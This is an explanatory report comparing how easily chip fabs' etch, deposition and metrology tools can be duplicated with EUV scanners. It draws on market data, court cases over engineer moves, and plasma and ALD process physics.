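# Whether etch, deposition and metrology tools are easier to duplicate than EUV scanners

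## What the tools do and what it means to duplicate them

Chip factories, or fabs, make processors and memory by building up many thin, patterned layers on silicon discs called wafers. The machine that gets most of the public attention is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which prints a chip's finest patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. Before and after each printing step, other machines add material to the wafer, remove it, clean the surface and check the result, and most of these machines have more than one maker. How fast the world could expand its output of AI chips depends partly on whether those makers, or new ones, can increase production more easily than ASML can.

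### One layer, step by step

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes seven steps for making a single layer. The fab deposits a film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive material called resist, prints a pattern in the resist, bakes and develops it, etches the film underneath, sometimes fires ions into the surface to tune its electrical behaviour, and strips off the resist. Then it starts on the next layer.

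A deposition tool does the first of these jobs by growing an insulating or conducting film on the wafer in a sealed chamber. In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the tool knocks atoms off a solid block of metal and lets them settle on the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), it feeds in gases that react at the surface. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits that reaction into separate doses, so the film grows roughly one atomic layer at a time. ALD is slow, but it coats the walls of deep, narrow features evenly. According to Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), the American toolmaker's annual filing to the US securities regulator, typical uses include making thin insulating spacers and filling narrow gaps, and such films must have almost no voids or defects.

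The scanner then projects light from a reticle, a plate that carries the master pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. EUV scanners use mirrors for this. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use lenses and light of 193 nanometres or longer, and they still print most chip layers. Fabs reserve EUV for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips.

After development, the resist covers some parts of the film and leaves others bare. An etch tool then transfers the pattern into the film by removing the bare parts with reactive gases, usually in the form of a plasma. The process is hard to control because the walls of a trench must be straight and the etching must stop at the right depth. Lam Research warns that even an atomic-level deviation in the shape of a feature can harm the finished device.

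Measurement tools check wafers without adding or removing material. KLA's *Chip Manufacturing 101*, a primer by the American company that leads this field, divides the work into inspection, which searches for contamination and for defects often smaller than 10 nanometres, and metrology, which checks the dimensions of lines, films and three-dimensional features. Fabs run these checks between process steps so that engineers can correct a drifting machine before it spoils weeks of wafers.

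Published counts of the steps needed to make a chip vary. ASML and Lam Research give hundreds, KLA gives more than a thousand, and Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer on ASML's website, gives thousands. They are probably counting different things. An advanced logic wafer may go through the lithography cycle 80 or more times, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Eighty rounds of ASML's seven steps make 560 operations, not counting cleaning, polishing or measurement, so a total above a thousand looks about right for a leading-edge AI processor. The wafer can spend up to six months in the fab.

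### Who makes the tools

*Semiconductor Fabs I*, a forum post, estimates that a single fab holds hundreds to thousands of tools and compares them to the mill, lathe and bandsaw of a machine shop. A handful of firms supply most of the tools. Applied Materials, an American company, has the widest range. Morningstar's investment research page *Lam Research Corp LRCX* ranks Lam Research first in etch and a clear second in deposition. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with both companies in etch.

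China has its own toolmakers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers them in its market data for 2019 to 2024. Naura sells etch tools and several kinds of deposition tool, AMEC sells etch tools and entered the CVD market in 2024, and Piotech specialises in deposition.

| Tool class | What it does | Makers include |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Prints the finest patterns | ASML only |
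| DUV scanner | Prints the other layers | ASML, Nikon; in China, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (older models) |
| Deposition | Adds films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ASM International, Wonik IPS; in China, Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Etch | Removes material to form the pattern | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Hitachi; in China, AMEC, Naura |
| Wet clean | Washes off particles and residue | Screen, Semes, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |
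| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between layers | Applied Materials; in China, Hwatsing |
| Metrology and inspection | Measures features and finds defects | KLA, ASML |

Memory fabs buy the same kinds of tools as processor fabs. AI processors need stacks of fast memory beside them, and ASML reports that memory makers increased their use of EUV in 2025, so processor and memory fabs compete for the same machines.

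### Why the scarcest tool group sets output

Applied Materials' *Products & Technologies* describes process systems as typically specialised to a single step, such as deposition or etch. The company also sells platforms that join several chambers under one vacuum, but each chamber still has its own task. A fab that is short of etchers cannot use its deposition tools instead.

A chip's recipe sets how many exposures, etches and film depositions each wafer needs, so to start more wafers each month, a fab needs more of every tool group in roughly the same proportions. Economists call such inputs complements. If one group can handle fewer wafers than the rest, wafers queue in front of it and the other tools stand idle for part of the day. That group is the binding constraint, and buying more of the idle tools does not increase output.

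The economist Piyush Akimitsu applies the same idea to AI as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treating it as a stack of required inputs in which models depend on computing power, computing power on chips, and chips on a short list of fabrication tools and materials. He scores each market on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches its maximum of 10,000 when there is one seller. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. He adds that a more expensive upstream input hardly changes the cost of the final product, because it makes up a small share of that cost, and that the real danger is going without the input. Something similar should be true inside a fab. A chipmaker short of scanners would pay much more for one, but a higher price would not get it one this quarter.

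Concentration is still an imperfect guide to scarcity, because the index counts sellers but does not measure how quickly they can expand. A sole supplier that can expand may cause no shortage. Five competing toolmakers could all run short at once if they buy the same valve from one small firm. Lam Research discloses that it can get certain components and sub-assemblies from only one supplier.

The proportions of tools are not completely fixed either. Without EUV, a fab can build one fine pattern out of several coarser DUV exposures, a method called multiple patterning. This takes extra masks, etches and films, and ASML promotes EUV partly as a way to avoid these steps. A fab that could get more process tools could therefore use them to partly make up for a shortage of EUV scanners, though with lower yield and slower production. Faster machines also change the proportions. ASML's NXE:3800E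 scanner handles 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the NXE:3600D, and the company has upgraded units already in customers' fabs to the full specification.

In ordinary years fabs order balanced sets of tools, toolmakers build to forecast, and no class of tool stays scarce for long. When demand jumps, the class whose supply grows most slowly limits how many chips fabs can make. Ease of duplication therefore matters only by comparison, so even if etch tools are hard to duplicate, scanners limit output if they are harder. This comparison has to hold for every class of tool the recipe needs, not just on average, because too few inspection tools would still cause a chip shortage even if etchers and polishing machines were plentiful.

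### Three meanings of "duplicate"

People who disagree about whether process tools are easy to duplicate are often talking about different feats.

The least demanding kind of duplication is *more units*, in which the present maker builds further copies of a design that fabs have already accepted. The maker doesn't have to invent anything, and the chipmaker already knows how to run the machine. Before a fab lets a tool process wafers for sale, it puts the tool through a long series of tests called qualification. Lam Research observes that once a chipmaker has qualified a supplier's tool for a step, it generally keeps that tool for that generation of chips. The fab's preferred model for a step is called its tool of record. The fab chooses the same model when it expands, so it already has most of the trust it needs in the new units. Production is limited by factory space, trained staff and parts.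 ASML's EUV line is an example. The company had planned to reach 110 scanners a year by 2028, at about $200 million each, and is now looking at perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

An *adequate tool* is one from a new maker that fabs can use in production, though perhaps only for older chips, or with lower yield (the share of chips that work), lower throughput or more downtime. Naura's record in PVD fits this description. CSET's figures show its share of the world market for these tools rising from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, so fabs are buying them in quantity. The figures do not show which steps or generations of chip the tools serve, and CSET cautions against inferring specific capabilities from market share. Export controls have also given Chinese fabs a strong reason to buy domestic machines, and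 a tool that satisfies a fab with few alternatives might not satisfy one that can order from Applied Materials.

A *leading-edge tool* meets the yield, throughput and uptime needs of the newest chips in volume production. An adequate tool can fall well short of this, because small losses compound over a long recipe. If a tool ruins one chip in 200 each time a wafer passes through it, a fab would hardly notice the loss on a single step, but it would lose nearly a tenth of its chips if it used that model for 20 steps. The newest designs are least forgiving in ALD, and Chinese makers held less than 1% of the ALD market in 2024. Low sales are weak evidence about what a laboratory can build, but they suggest that few fabs yet rely on Chinese ALD tools for production.

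Whether a machine is easy to duplicate can depend on what "duplicate" means. ASML can build more EUV scanners, and is doing so, but no other company sells even an adequate one. China's share of lithography sales is close to zero overall and 4% in the i-line segment, which uses light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres, 27 times that of EUV. The established makers of PVD tools can also build more, and a newcomer has won a tenth of that market with tools that are at least adequate. Its market share doesn't show whether its tools match the best.

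The relevant meaning of "duplicate" also depends on the question. Someone asking whether export controls can keep China from making advanced chips mostly needs to know whether new makers can build adequate tools, since the established makers are the ones under restriction. Someone asking whether the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could triple its output needs to know whether toolmakers can supply more units, because TSMC can buy from all of them. Evidence from one case proves very little about the other, but the two are easy to confuse.

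### Takeoff

In writing about AI, takeoff means a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and in which demand for chips rises far faster than in the past. Both the AI systems doing the research and the experiments they run need chips. If the supply of chips stood still, any further progress would have to come from better software on the same hardware, and people who study the question disagree about how far that could go. A rapid build-out of fabs would provide more hardware for the research.

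Demand is already growing quickly by the industry's standards. Applied Materials expects spending on wafer fabrication equipment to rise more than 30% in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand*, 2026). Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told analysts that the pace would depend on how fast the supply chain could expand (Asianet Newsable, *AMAT CEO Says Chip Demand Robust, Adds ‘Multiyear’ Fab Investments Are Needed*). A takeoff would raise demand well beyond this forecast.

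*Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that chipmaking equipment typically takes 18 months to two years to arrive after it is ordered, and the first wafers may need months more to get through the fab. A tool ordered on the first day of a takeoff would therefore yield finished chips about two years later at best. If the takeoff lasted only a year, it would run almost entirely on chips and tools already in the pipeline, and the ability to duplicate tools would make little difference. Over three or four years, the established makers' capacity to build more units would matter a great deal. New makers would need longer, since they have to design a tool and get it qualified before a fab will order it in volume.

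## The case that process tools are easier to duplicate

Discussions of chip supply often treat the EUV scanner as the hard part of equipping a fab and the other tools as the part that money can buy. Put together, the views of two analysts, a research centre and a toolmaker's founder make an argument like this:

1. Several firms already make each kind of process tool, while ASML alone makes EUV scanners.
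2. Process tools are simpler machines than scanners, and a maker can sell them one step at a time.
3. The know-how for building them moves with engineers who change employers.
4. Chinese toolmakers have won customers in etch and deposition and almost none in lithography.
5. So if demand for chips shot up, the supply of process tools would catch up sooner, and scanners would set the limit.

### Who holds it

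Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, comes closest to saying that process tools are easier to duplicate. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks fabs and data centres. He thinks clean rooms, the filtered halls that house the tools, are the scarcest input in 2026 and 2027, because memory makers built almost no fabs while prices were low and a new one takes about two years to build. He expects ASML to become the constraint by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that it makes about 70 EUV scanners a year, rising to a little over 100 by 2030, and that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips needs about three and a half of them. ASML's own plan is already above his figure, which eases the shortage he predicts but need not change which tool runs short first.

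Patel calls the other tools bottlenecks too, "although their supply chains are not as complex as ASML's", and notes that Applied Materials and Lam Research are expanding a lot. An EUV scanner has four main modules (the light source, the reticle stage, the wafer stage and the optics), each with its own chain of specialists. He guesses that the German firm Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the optics, and he doubts that anyone could train more of them quickly. He also says that ASML and Zeiss have not tried to expand on a large scale because they expect less demand than he does. Some of the scarcity is therefore their choice, and they could change their minds, though the extra scanners would take years to arrive.

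The others who hold this view are talking about China. CSET found that Chinese firms gained ground in polishing, etch and deposition while their share of lithography barely moved. It calls lithography the most complex class of tool and the critical constraint on Chinese chipmaking. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner told Ma (2026), in *China narrows semiconductor gap*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that Chinese fabs now use domestic tools widely, "with the exception of lithography machines". His example was Naura, whose etch tools a Chinese company uses to make advanced memory. Ma also quotes Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC, who said in 2025 that AMEC's products covered 30% of all categories of chipmaking equipment, and that with partners it hoped to cover 60% of the high-end categories in five to ten years. Yin's company sells these tools, and his percentages count types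 of machine, so they do not measure how well the machines perform.

The Chinese evidence can support Patel's conclusion only indirectly, by suggesting that process tools are easier to make. It is mostly about making adequate tools, whereas his conclusion is mostly about making more units.

### Many makers and simpler machines

When several firms make a tool, a fab can try another supplier if one has a full order book. A newcomer also has several firms to learn and recruit from, and it can start in a small niche and use its earnings there to fund harder projects. For example, CSET values the 2024 market for dry stripping tools, which remove leftover resist, at about $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etch.

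Lithography toolmakers can also start with easier machines that use older light sources, but Chinese firms have not progressed far. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the only Chinese company selling scanners in any volume, makes a machine for 90-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. A more advanced Chinese scanner, on trial at the chipmaker SMIC, resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

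People who hold this view mostly assert that process tools are simpler. CSET ranks polishing tools as less complex than other fabrication tools and scanners as the most complex, but gives no measure of complexity. The growth of Hwatsing, a Chinese maker of polishing tools, is better evidence, because it suggests that a university group could make substantial progress with this class of tool. The company came out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000, and CSET puts China's share of the polishing market at 1.5% in 2022 and almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it Hwatsing's.

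Yin said on Chinese television in May 2026 that AMEC decided in December 2023 to enter the market for large flat-panel display equipment, built a working prototype in 12 months and shipped a tool to a customer's production line within 18. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has independently verified this. Display tools also face different demands from tools for leading-edge chips. Even if the dates are right, they suggest that AMEC can engineer a large machine quickly but don't show how long an advanced etcher would take.

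### Know-how that changes employers

The know-how premise relies heavily on Yin's career. He worked in Silicon Valley for 20 years, at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials. At Lam he led the development of the Rainbow oxide etcher, a successful machine for cutting insulating films, and began early work on inductively coupled plasma, in which a coil energises the etching gas. SEMI, the industry's trade association, says in its biography of Yin that this method later became the most popular in the industry. In 2004, at 60, he went to Shanghai and founded AMEC.

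Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) counts 15 engineers who joined him from Silicon Valley. A Chinese article quoted in a legal scholar's blog post, China IPR's *Semiconductor Patent Litigation Part 2* (2018), puts the number above 30 and says American officials confiscated all of the group's process documents and design drawings. The article is a patriotic profile and may exaggerate. If the confiscation claim is true, the engineers brought only their own knowledge to Shanghai.

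Yin's former employers went to court. Applied Materials sued AMEC in October 2007, alleging that it had misappropriated trade secrets. Applied also relied on a clause in its employment contracts that gave it any related invention a former employee disclosed within a year of leaving. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held the clause void in *Applied Materials, Inc. v. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (Shanghai) Co.* (2009). California law forbids contracts that stop people from practising their trade, and the judge found that this one penalised honest engineers along with dishonest ones. Employers there can still protect their confidential information.

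The companies settled in January 2010, before any verdict on the trade secrets. They agreed to own the disputed patent families jointly and to collaborate in future, and AMEC paid a sum that Applied Materials (2010) did not disclose. DigiTimes' *Chinese IC equipment maker AMEC wins lawsuit against Lam Research* lists the case among AMEC's victories, which seems generous, since AMEC paid Applied Materials and now shares the patents. But AMEC stayed in business and kept the right to use the technology, which probably mattered most to a newcomer.

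Lam did worse when it sued AMEC in Taiwan for patent infringement in 2009, and according to China IPR it had lost its last appeal by 2012. AMEC had meanwhile sued Lam in Shanghai, alleging that Lam had infringed its trade secrets in plasma etching, and DigiTimes reports that AMEC won a final judgment in June 2023. That judgment is not evidence of where AMEC's know-how came from. A third American company, Veeco, makes deposition tools that grow films from metal-organic gases. In 2017 it won an injunction in New York against one of AMEC's suppliers. A court in Fujian then ordered Veeco's Shanghai subsidiary to stop selling a competing machine in China, apparently without hearing its side, and the companies settled in early 2018.

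So lawsuits did not keep AMEC out of the market, but it grew slowly even though Yin and his colleagues already knew how to design an etcher. In CSET's data, AMEC had about 5% of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024, and it gained nearly all of this after 2019, some 15 years after they arrived. In those later years, export controls began pushing Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. Designers cannot bring customers' trust from a previous job, or the experience of running a particular machine on customers' production lines.

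This route has also narrowed since 2004. Since October 2022, US rules have barred US citizens and residents from helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China. Caixin reports that Yin has given up his US citizenship and regained his Chinese nationality, but a younger engineer considering the same move would face a harder choice than he did.

### Know-how that comes with a company

Buying a toolmaker looks like a more complete way to get its knowledge, because the drawings, staff and customers come too. In 2016 the Chinese firm Beijing E-Town bought Mattson Technology, an American maker of stripping, etch and heat-treatment tools. Caixin's *Applied Materials Sued by Chinese Rival for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that in 2023 E-Town held 34.6% of the world market for dry stripping tools and 13% for rapid thermal processing, which heats wafers in brief bursts, but 0.21% of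 the far larger dry etch market. The purchase had given E-Town a strong position in a small niche, but seven years of ownership had not made it a significant etch company.

The purchase gave E-Town no deposition tools, because Mattson made none, but E-Town said publicly that it wanted to enter that market. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Mattson Technology, Inc. v. Applied Materials, Inc.* (2023), Mattson hired 17 Applied Materials employees in 14 months from January 2021, ten of them from the group that makes tools for depositing insulating films. One of the ten, Canfeng Lai, emailed confidential Applied documents to his personal accounts before he left. He said he wanted souvenirs, but later admitted that some of the documents related to his new job.

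The appeal court upheld an order barring Lai and Mattson from using the documents, and paused Applied's suit against Mattson until an arbitrator had resolved the claims against Lai. It did not decide whether Mattson had used any of Applied's information. Both defendants maintain that Lai never passed any on, and Mattson Technology (2023) called Applied's accusations unfounded. Even on Mattson's account, the hiring shows how specific this knowledge is. Mattson already made etch tools and its engineers understood plasmas and vacuum chambers, but it still recruited from a rival when it wanted to build a related kind of machine.

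People moved in the other direction as well. In *Mattson Technology, Inc. v. Applied Materials, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mattson to pursue a claim that Applied had hired two of its engineers and then patented their secret methods for controlling plasma. The judge had to assume at that stage that Mattson's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. E-Town filed a similar complaint in Beijing the next year, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip-Gear Maker Sued in China Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025). If both sides' complaints have merit, engineers carry ideas around the whole industry, and the leaders benefit as well as the newcomers.

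### Whether people who left ASML did the same for scanners

Reuters has reported that former ASML staff also helped China build a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026), which relays part of the Reuters account, adds that the builders used components from older ASML systems and that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. Former staff have therefore brought some scanner know-how to China, but the use of ASML parts suggests that they could not bring all of it.

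The likely reason is that knowledge of how to build a scanner is spread more widely. At Lam, Yin had led the development of a whole etcher, so one person could arrive in Shanghai understanding most of the machine. For a scanner, the equivalent knowledge is divided among ASML in the Netherlands, its light-source subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, Zeiss, and a supply chain that Patel puts at more than ten thousand companies. Someone who leaves ASML may know how the modules fit together without knowing how Zeiss makes a mirror. California's rule on employment contracts also covers Cymer's staff in San Diego but not the engineers in the Netherlands and Germany.

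Patel expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, though not to make many. He points to ASML, which had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. He is confident that China will make its own DUV scanners by 2030. On his view, then, know-how does reach would-be scanner makers, but they take longer than etch toolmakers to turn it into a product.

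### What else has to be true

Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion, which has to hold for every class of process tool. The premises are based mostly on etch, deposition and polishing, and include little evidence on inspection or ALD, or on whether parts suppliers could keep up.

The Chinese record supports this case only if it reflects how hard the machines are to make, and it may partly reflect what fabs could still import. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers accounted for 42% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, so a Chinese scanner had to compete with ASML's DUV machines. Imports cannot be the whole explanation, though. Yin complains that Chinese fabs still choose foreign tools out of habit, which implies that they can get some, and AMEC and Naura gained customers despite that competition.

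New toolmakers would matter in a takeoff only if TSMC and the other fabs that produce most AI chips bought from them. Otherwise, the argument depends on whether Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron can build more units faster than ASML can, and we can learn little about that from engineers changing jobs.

Finally, chipmakers would have to be unable to work around a shortage of scanners. Plentiful etch and deposition tools would make multiple patterning more practical, so the argument's premises partly undercut its conclusion. The interviewer asked Patel whether 7-nanometre fabs could fill the gap. He thought it possible in a scramble, when extra computing power might be worth the higher cost and electricity use, but unlikely on a large scale. Models run across hundreds of chips at once, and older chips lose more time passing data between them because each does less of the work.

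## The case that process tools have deep moats of their own

People who think process tools are hard to duplicate say most of the difficulty is in getting a working machine to produce good chips. On their view, a competitor can copy an etcher's chamber but not the process that runs inside it. That process includes the recipe (the gas flows, pressures, voltages, temperatures and timings for one step), the adjustments that make many chambers behave alike, and the experience of keeping them alike for years. Toolmakers build up this knowledge by working with chipmakers, so a rival would learn little of it by taking a machine apart.

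### How a plasma cuts a trench

An etch tool pumps the air out of its chamber, lets in gas at low pressure and applies radio-frequency power. Fast electrons knock electrons off some gas molecules, leaving positive ions, and break others into neutral, highly reactive fragments called radicals. The resulting mixture is called a plasma. The right gas depends on the film being etched. According to *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026), chlorine and hydrogen bromide suit silicon, while fluorocarbons suit silicon dioxide and silicon nitride, two common insulators.

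A voltage pulls the ions straight down, so they hit the floor of a trench and mostly miss its walls. Radicals drift in from every direction and also etch the walls. Radicals far outnumber ions, and a higher proportion of ions gives straighter walls but slower etching (*Plasma Nanoscience*, 2013).

One way to keep a trench's walls straight is to coat them. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) describes the Bosch process, which does this in cycles. After a short etch opens the trench, the tool deposits a thin layer of polymer on the floor and walls. Ions strike the floor and clear the polymer there, but leave it on the walls. Fluorine then removes some of the exposed silicon, and the cycle repeats with fresh polymer. Each cycle leaves a small scallop in the wall. Other recipes deposit and remove the protective layer at the same time, so the engineer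 has to balance two opposing reactions.

The plasma must also spare the mask above the film and the layer below it. Selectivity is how many times faster the plasma etches the film than these other materials. Raising selectivity can make the etch worse in other ways. In *Inductively Coupled Plasma etching of amorphous silicon nanostructures over nanotopography* (2013), a gas mixture with 73% sulphur hexafluoride etched silicon 34 times as fast as oxide, but it etched in all directions.

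The SPIE article *Plasma etch challenges for next-generation semiconductor manufacturing* lists several requirements that a single etch must meet at once, including high selectivity, vertical walls, and a uniform etch speed across the whole wafer and between narrow and wide features. EUV makes selectivity more important because EUV resist is very thin, and the plasma can wear through it before it finishes etching the film underneath. A fab that moves to EUV scanners therefore needs better etching too.

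### Why a deep, narrow hole is harder

The most extreme etches are in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Manufacturers stack hundreds of alternating layers of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride, then etch holes through the stack that are at least 100 times as deep as they are wide. Radicals bounce off the walls on the way down, and *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching* estimates that about 1% of them reach the bottom. Ions therefore have to do most of the etching there.

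Simulations in *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (2025) agree with an established rule that the number of atoms each ion removes rises with the square root of its energy, so quadrupling the energy only doubles the yield. Energetic ions also wear away the mask. At low energy, ions made of silicon and chlorine can deposit silicon on the surface instead of etching it.

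Electric charge also makes deep holes hard to etch. Ions carry positive charge to the bottom of the hole, while electrons, which travel in all directions, tend to land near the top. The charge at the bottom can slow or deflect later ions. If it builds up unevenly, the hole twists and may miss the contact it should reach. The hole also etches more slowly as it deepens, because fewer ions reach the bottom and waste gas takes longer to escape. But *From Basics to Frontiers* (2023), a review of plasma work on polymer films, describes narrow features that etch faster than open areas, perhaps because charge at the bottom strengthens the electric field. Engineers therefore can't assume that charging always has the same effect.

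Researchers are still looking for better ways to etch deep, narrow holes. *Ion-neutral and neutral-neutral scattering in argon at KeV energies* (2026), from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, studies beams of fast neutral atoms, which would carry no charge into the hole. Existing methods make these beams by bouncing ions off a surface, which wears out and contaminates the wafer. These problems get worse as the depth of the holes approaches 100 times their width.

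A toolmaker's record in flash is only indirect evidence about its tools for AI processors. Processors have no holes like those in flash, and etching a processor depends more on stopping at the right depth and leaving delicate shapes intact. The compromises between speed, direction and selectivity are similar, however. The fast memory beside the processors is DRAM, which differs from flash but has narrow capacitor holes of its own.

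### Growing a film layer by layer

In atomic layer deposition, the tool first sends in a vapour called a precursor, whose molecules attach to reactive sites on the wafer. The reaction is called self-limiting because it stops once the sites are full, however much vapour remains. The tool then purges the leftover vapour with an inert gas, sends in a second gas that completes the layer and creates new reactive sites, and purges again.

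Suppose each cycle adds 0.1 nanometres and takes five seconds, three of them for the purges. A 6-nanometre film needs 60 cycles, or five minutes. A single-wafer chamber would treat 12 wafers an hour, so a fab would need about 18 such chambers to keep pace with one NXE:3800E scanner at 220 wafers an hour. Toolmakers reduce this number by treating several wafers together, but fabs still value speed highly, and shortening the purge is a tempting way to increase it.

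If the purge is too short, leftover precursor meets the second gas and the reaction no longer limits itself. The film then grows thicker near the mouth of a hole and can seal it before the bottom is properly coated. Deep structures need longer purges because the gases take longer to get in and out. If the purges took 15 seconds a cycle instead of three, the same film would take 17 minutes. Many precursors are also liquids or solids at room temperature, so the tool has to heat them enough to evaporate them without breaking them down, then deliver the same dose every time.

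Self-limitation makes one part of the job easier for a newcomer, because the chemistry sets the thickness of each layer and small errors in gas flow matter less. A laboratory can make a very good film slowly, but it is harder to coat deep shapes fast enough for a fab, with chemicals that behave consistently.

Etch and deposition also depend on each other. Atomic Limits' *Foundations of atomic level plasma processing in nanoelectronics* (2022) describes how flash makers use plasmas to build a stack of up to 232 layers, etch channels through it and line the channel walls. If the etch leaves a bowed channel, the liner is harder to deposit evenly. Lam sells both kinds of tool, so it can adjust both steps, while a company that sells only deposition tools has to work with whatever shape another company's etcher leaves.

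### Making many chambers behave alike

If a step takes five minutes, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs about six chambers for that step, even if they never stop for cleaning. For 300 such steps it would need about 1,800. Wafers go to whichever suitable chamber is free, so every chamber assigned to a step has to give the same result, which engineers call chamber matching. If the fab lets a 6-nanometre film vary by 1%, the chambers have to agree to within 0.06 nanometres on average, about a quarter of the width of a silicon atom.

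Chambers built from the same drawings start to behave differently as parts wear and residue builds up on the walls. Fabs can measure only some of their wafers, so engineers try to infer the results for the rest from the tool's sensor readings. Han, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, did this with 804 production wafers from Intel. They used expert judgement to pick 30 of more than 1,000 equipment variables, and the sensors recorded those 30 ten times a second. Their best model explained 72% of the variation in thickness across the four films they scored, and a simple neural network explained 71%.

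Han and colleagues kept the thicknesses confidential, so the unexplained variation may be very small in absolute terms. A larger sample might also explain more of it. They also found signs that earlier conditions in the chamber affect later layers. A newcomer that copied the hardware exactly would still have to learn these effects without an established fab's records. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* estimates that, for the newest generations of chips, a single batch of wafers can generate 300 to 800 gigabytes of data.

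Matching also makes it awkward to mix suppliers. If a fab runs five Lam chambers on a step and adds a sixth from a newcomer, it has to match two designs that drift in different ways. It can avoid this by buying the sixth from Lam.

### Recipes that toolmaker and chipmaker develop together

Engineers still find recipes largely by hand. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes highly trained engineers searching for a workable combination of settings, with experiments so expensive that algorithms have little data to learn from. Its authors work at Lam, so they are describing their own employer's main skill, but the scale of the problem is easy to check. A tool with ten settings and five possible values for each has almost ten million combinations, and an engineer can test only a tiny fraction of them.

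Much of the science is public. *Future of plasma etching for microelectronics* (Oehrlein, Brandstadter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field, and two of the Lam researchers, Kanarik and Richard Gottscho, are among its many co-authors. But a chipmaker can't learn from general science which settings suit its own films, masks and neighbouring steps. It has to find them by processing wafers, usually with the toolmaker's help.

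This work begins long before production. Harmeet Singh, who runs Lam's etch business, told the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest that Lam was working with leading customers on the problems of flash memory with 1,000 layers, which the industry expects around the end of the decade. A chipmaker shapes its process around the tools it uses for development. A newcomer that arrives after the process is settled has to reproduce a result designed on someone else's machine and go through many months of qualification before it earns anything from the step. If it misses that generation of chips, the next good opportunity may be years away.

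### What a large fleet adds

Singh also said that Lam's etchers had made the memory channels in more than 100 million flash wafers. A company with that much experience has seen rare faults that a newcomer has not, and it may recognise in one fab a problem that it solved in another. But chipmakers guard their recipes, so it is unclear how much of what a toolmaker learns from one customer it can use with another.

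Toolmakers also earn a lot from machines they have already sold. In the quarter ending 28 June 2026, Lam Research (2026) reported $2.47 billion of customer support revenue, 37% of its total. This includes new tools for older chips as well as service, spare parts and upgrades, so it overstates revenue from machines already sold. Customer support revenue grew 43% from a year earlier, while revenue from new leading-edge systems grew 24%. The money pays for engineers who work on customers' tools, and their experience can inform the next design.

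Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has idle foreign tools because suppliers under export controls no longer provide parts and field service on normal terms. SMIC also lost yield in 2025 to problems with maintaining and validating equipment. This suggests that owning the original tool isn't enough to keep it running well, although a missing valve could idle a tool as easily as missing expertise.

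These barriers hinder new makers much more than established ones, whose customers already have recipes for their tools. But engineers still have to install each extra chamber and match it to the others, so a toolmaker that doubled its output would need many more trained field staff.

### Who holds this view

Much of the case comes from companies that profit if customers and investors believe it. Their conduct is also not entirely consistent with the claim that nobody can copy a process. Applied Materials has spent years in court trying to stop AMEC and Mattson from using its confidential information, which suggests it thinks a rival could benefit from that information.

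The heads of Chinese firms have reason to play down their weaknesses, so their testimony might seem more persuasive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the chiefs of Naura, the flash maker YMTC and the design-software firm Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". But their article, *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), applies the description to the Chinese chip industry as a whole. It says this weakness causes repetitive competition and infighting. According to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026), the article counts more than 180 Chinese companies in wafer fabrication equipment.

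The executives were therefore complaining mainly about scattered effort, which mergers might reduce. Pan and Chen of Reuters report that the executives singled out the EUV scanner, with its 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, as needing a national effort. The executives' remark is weak evidence that etch and deposition tools have deep moats.

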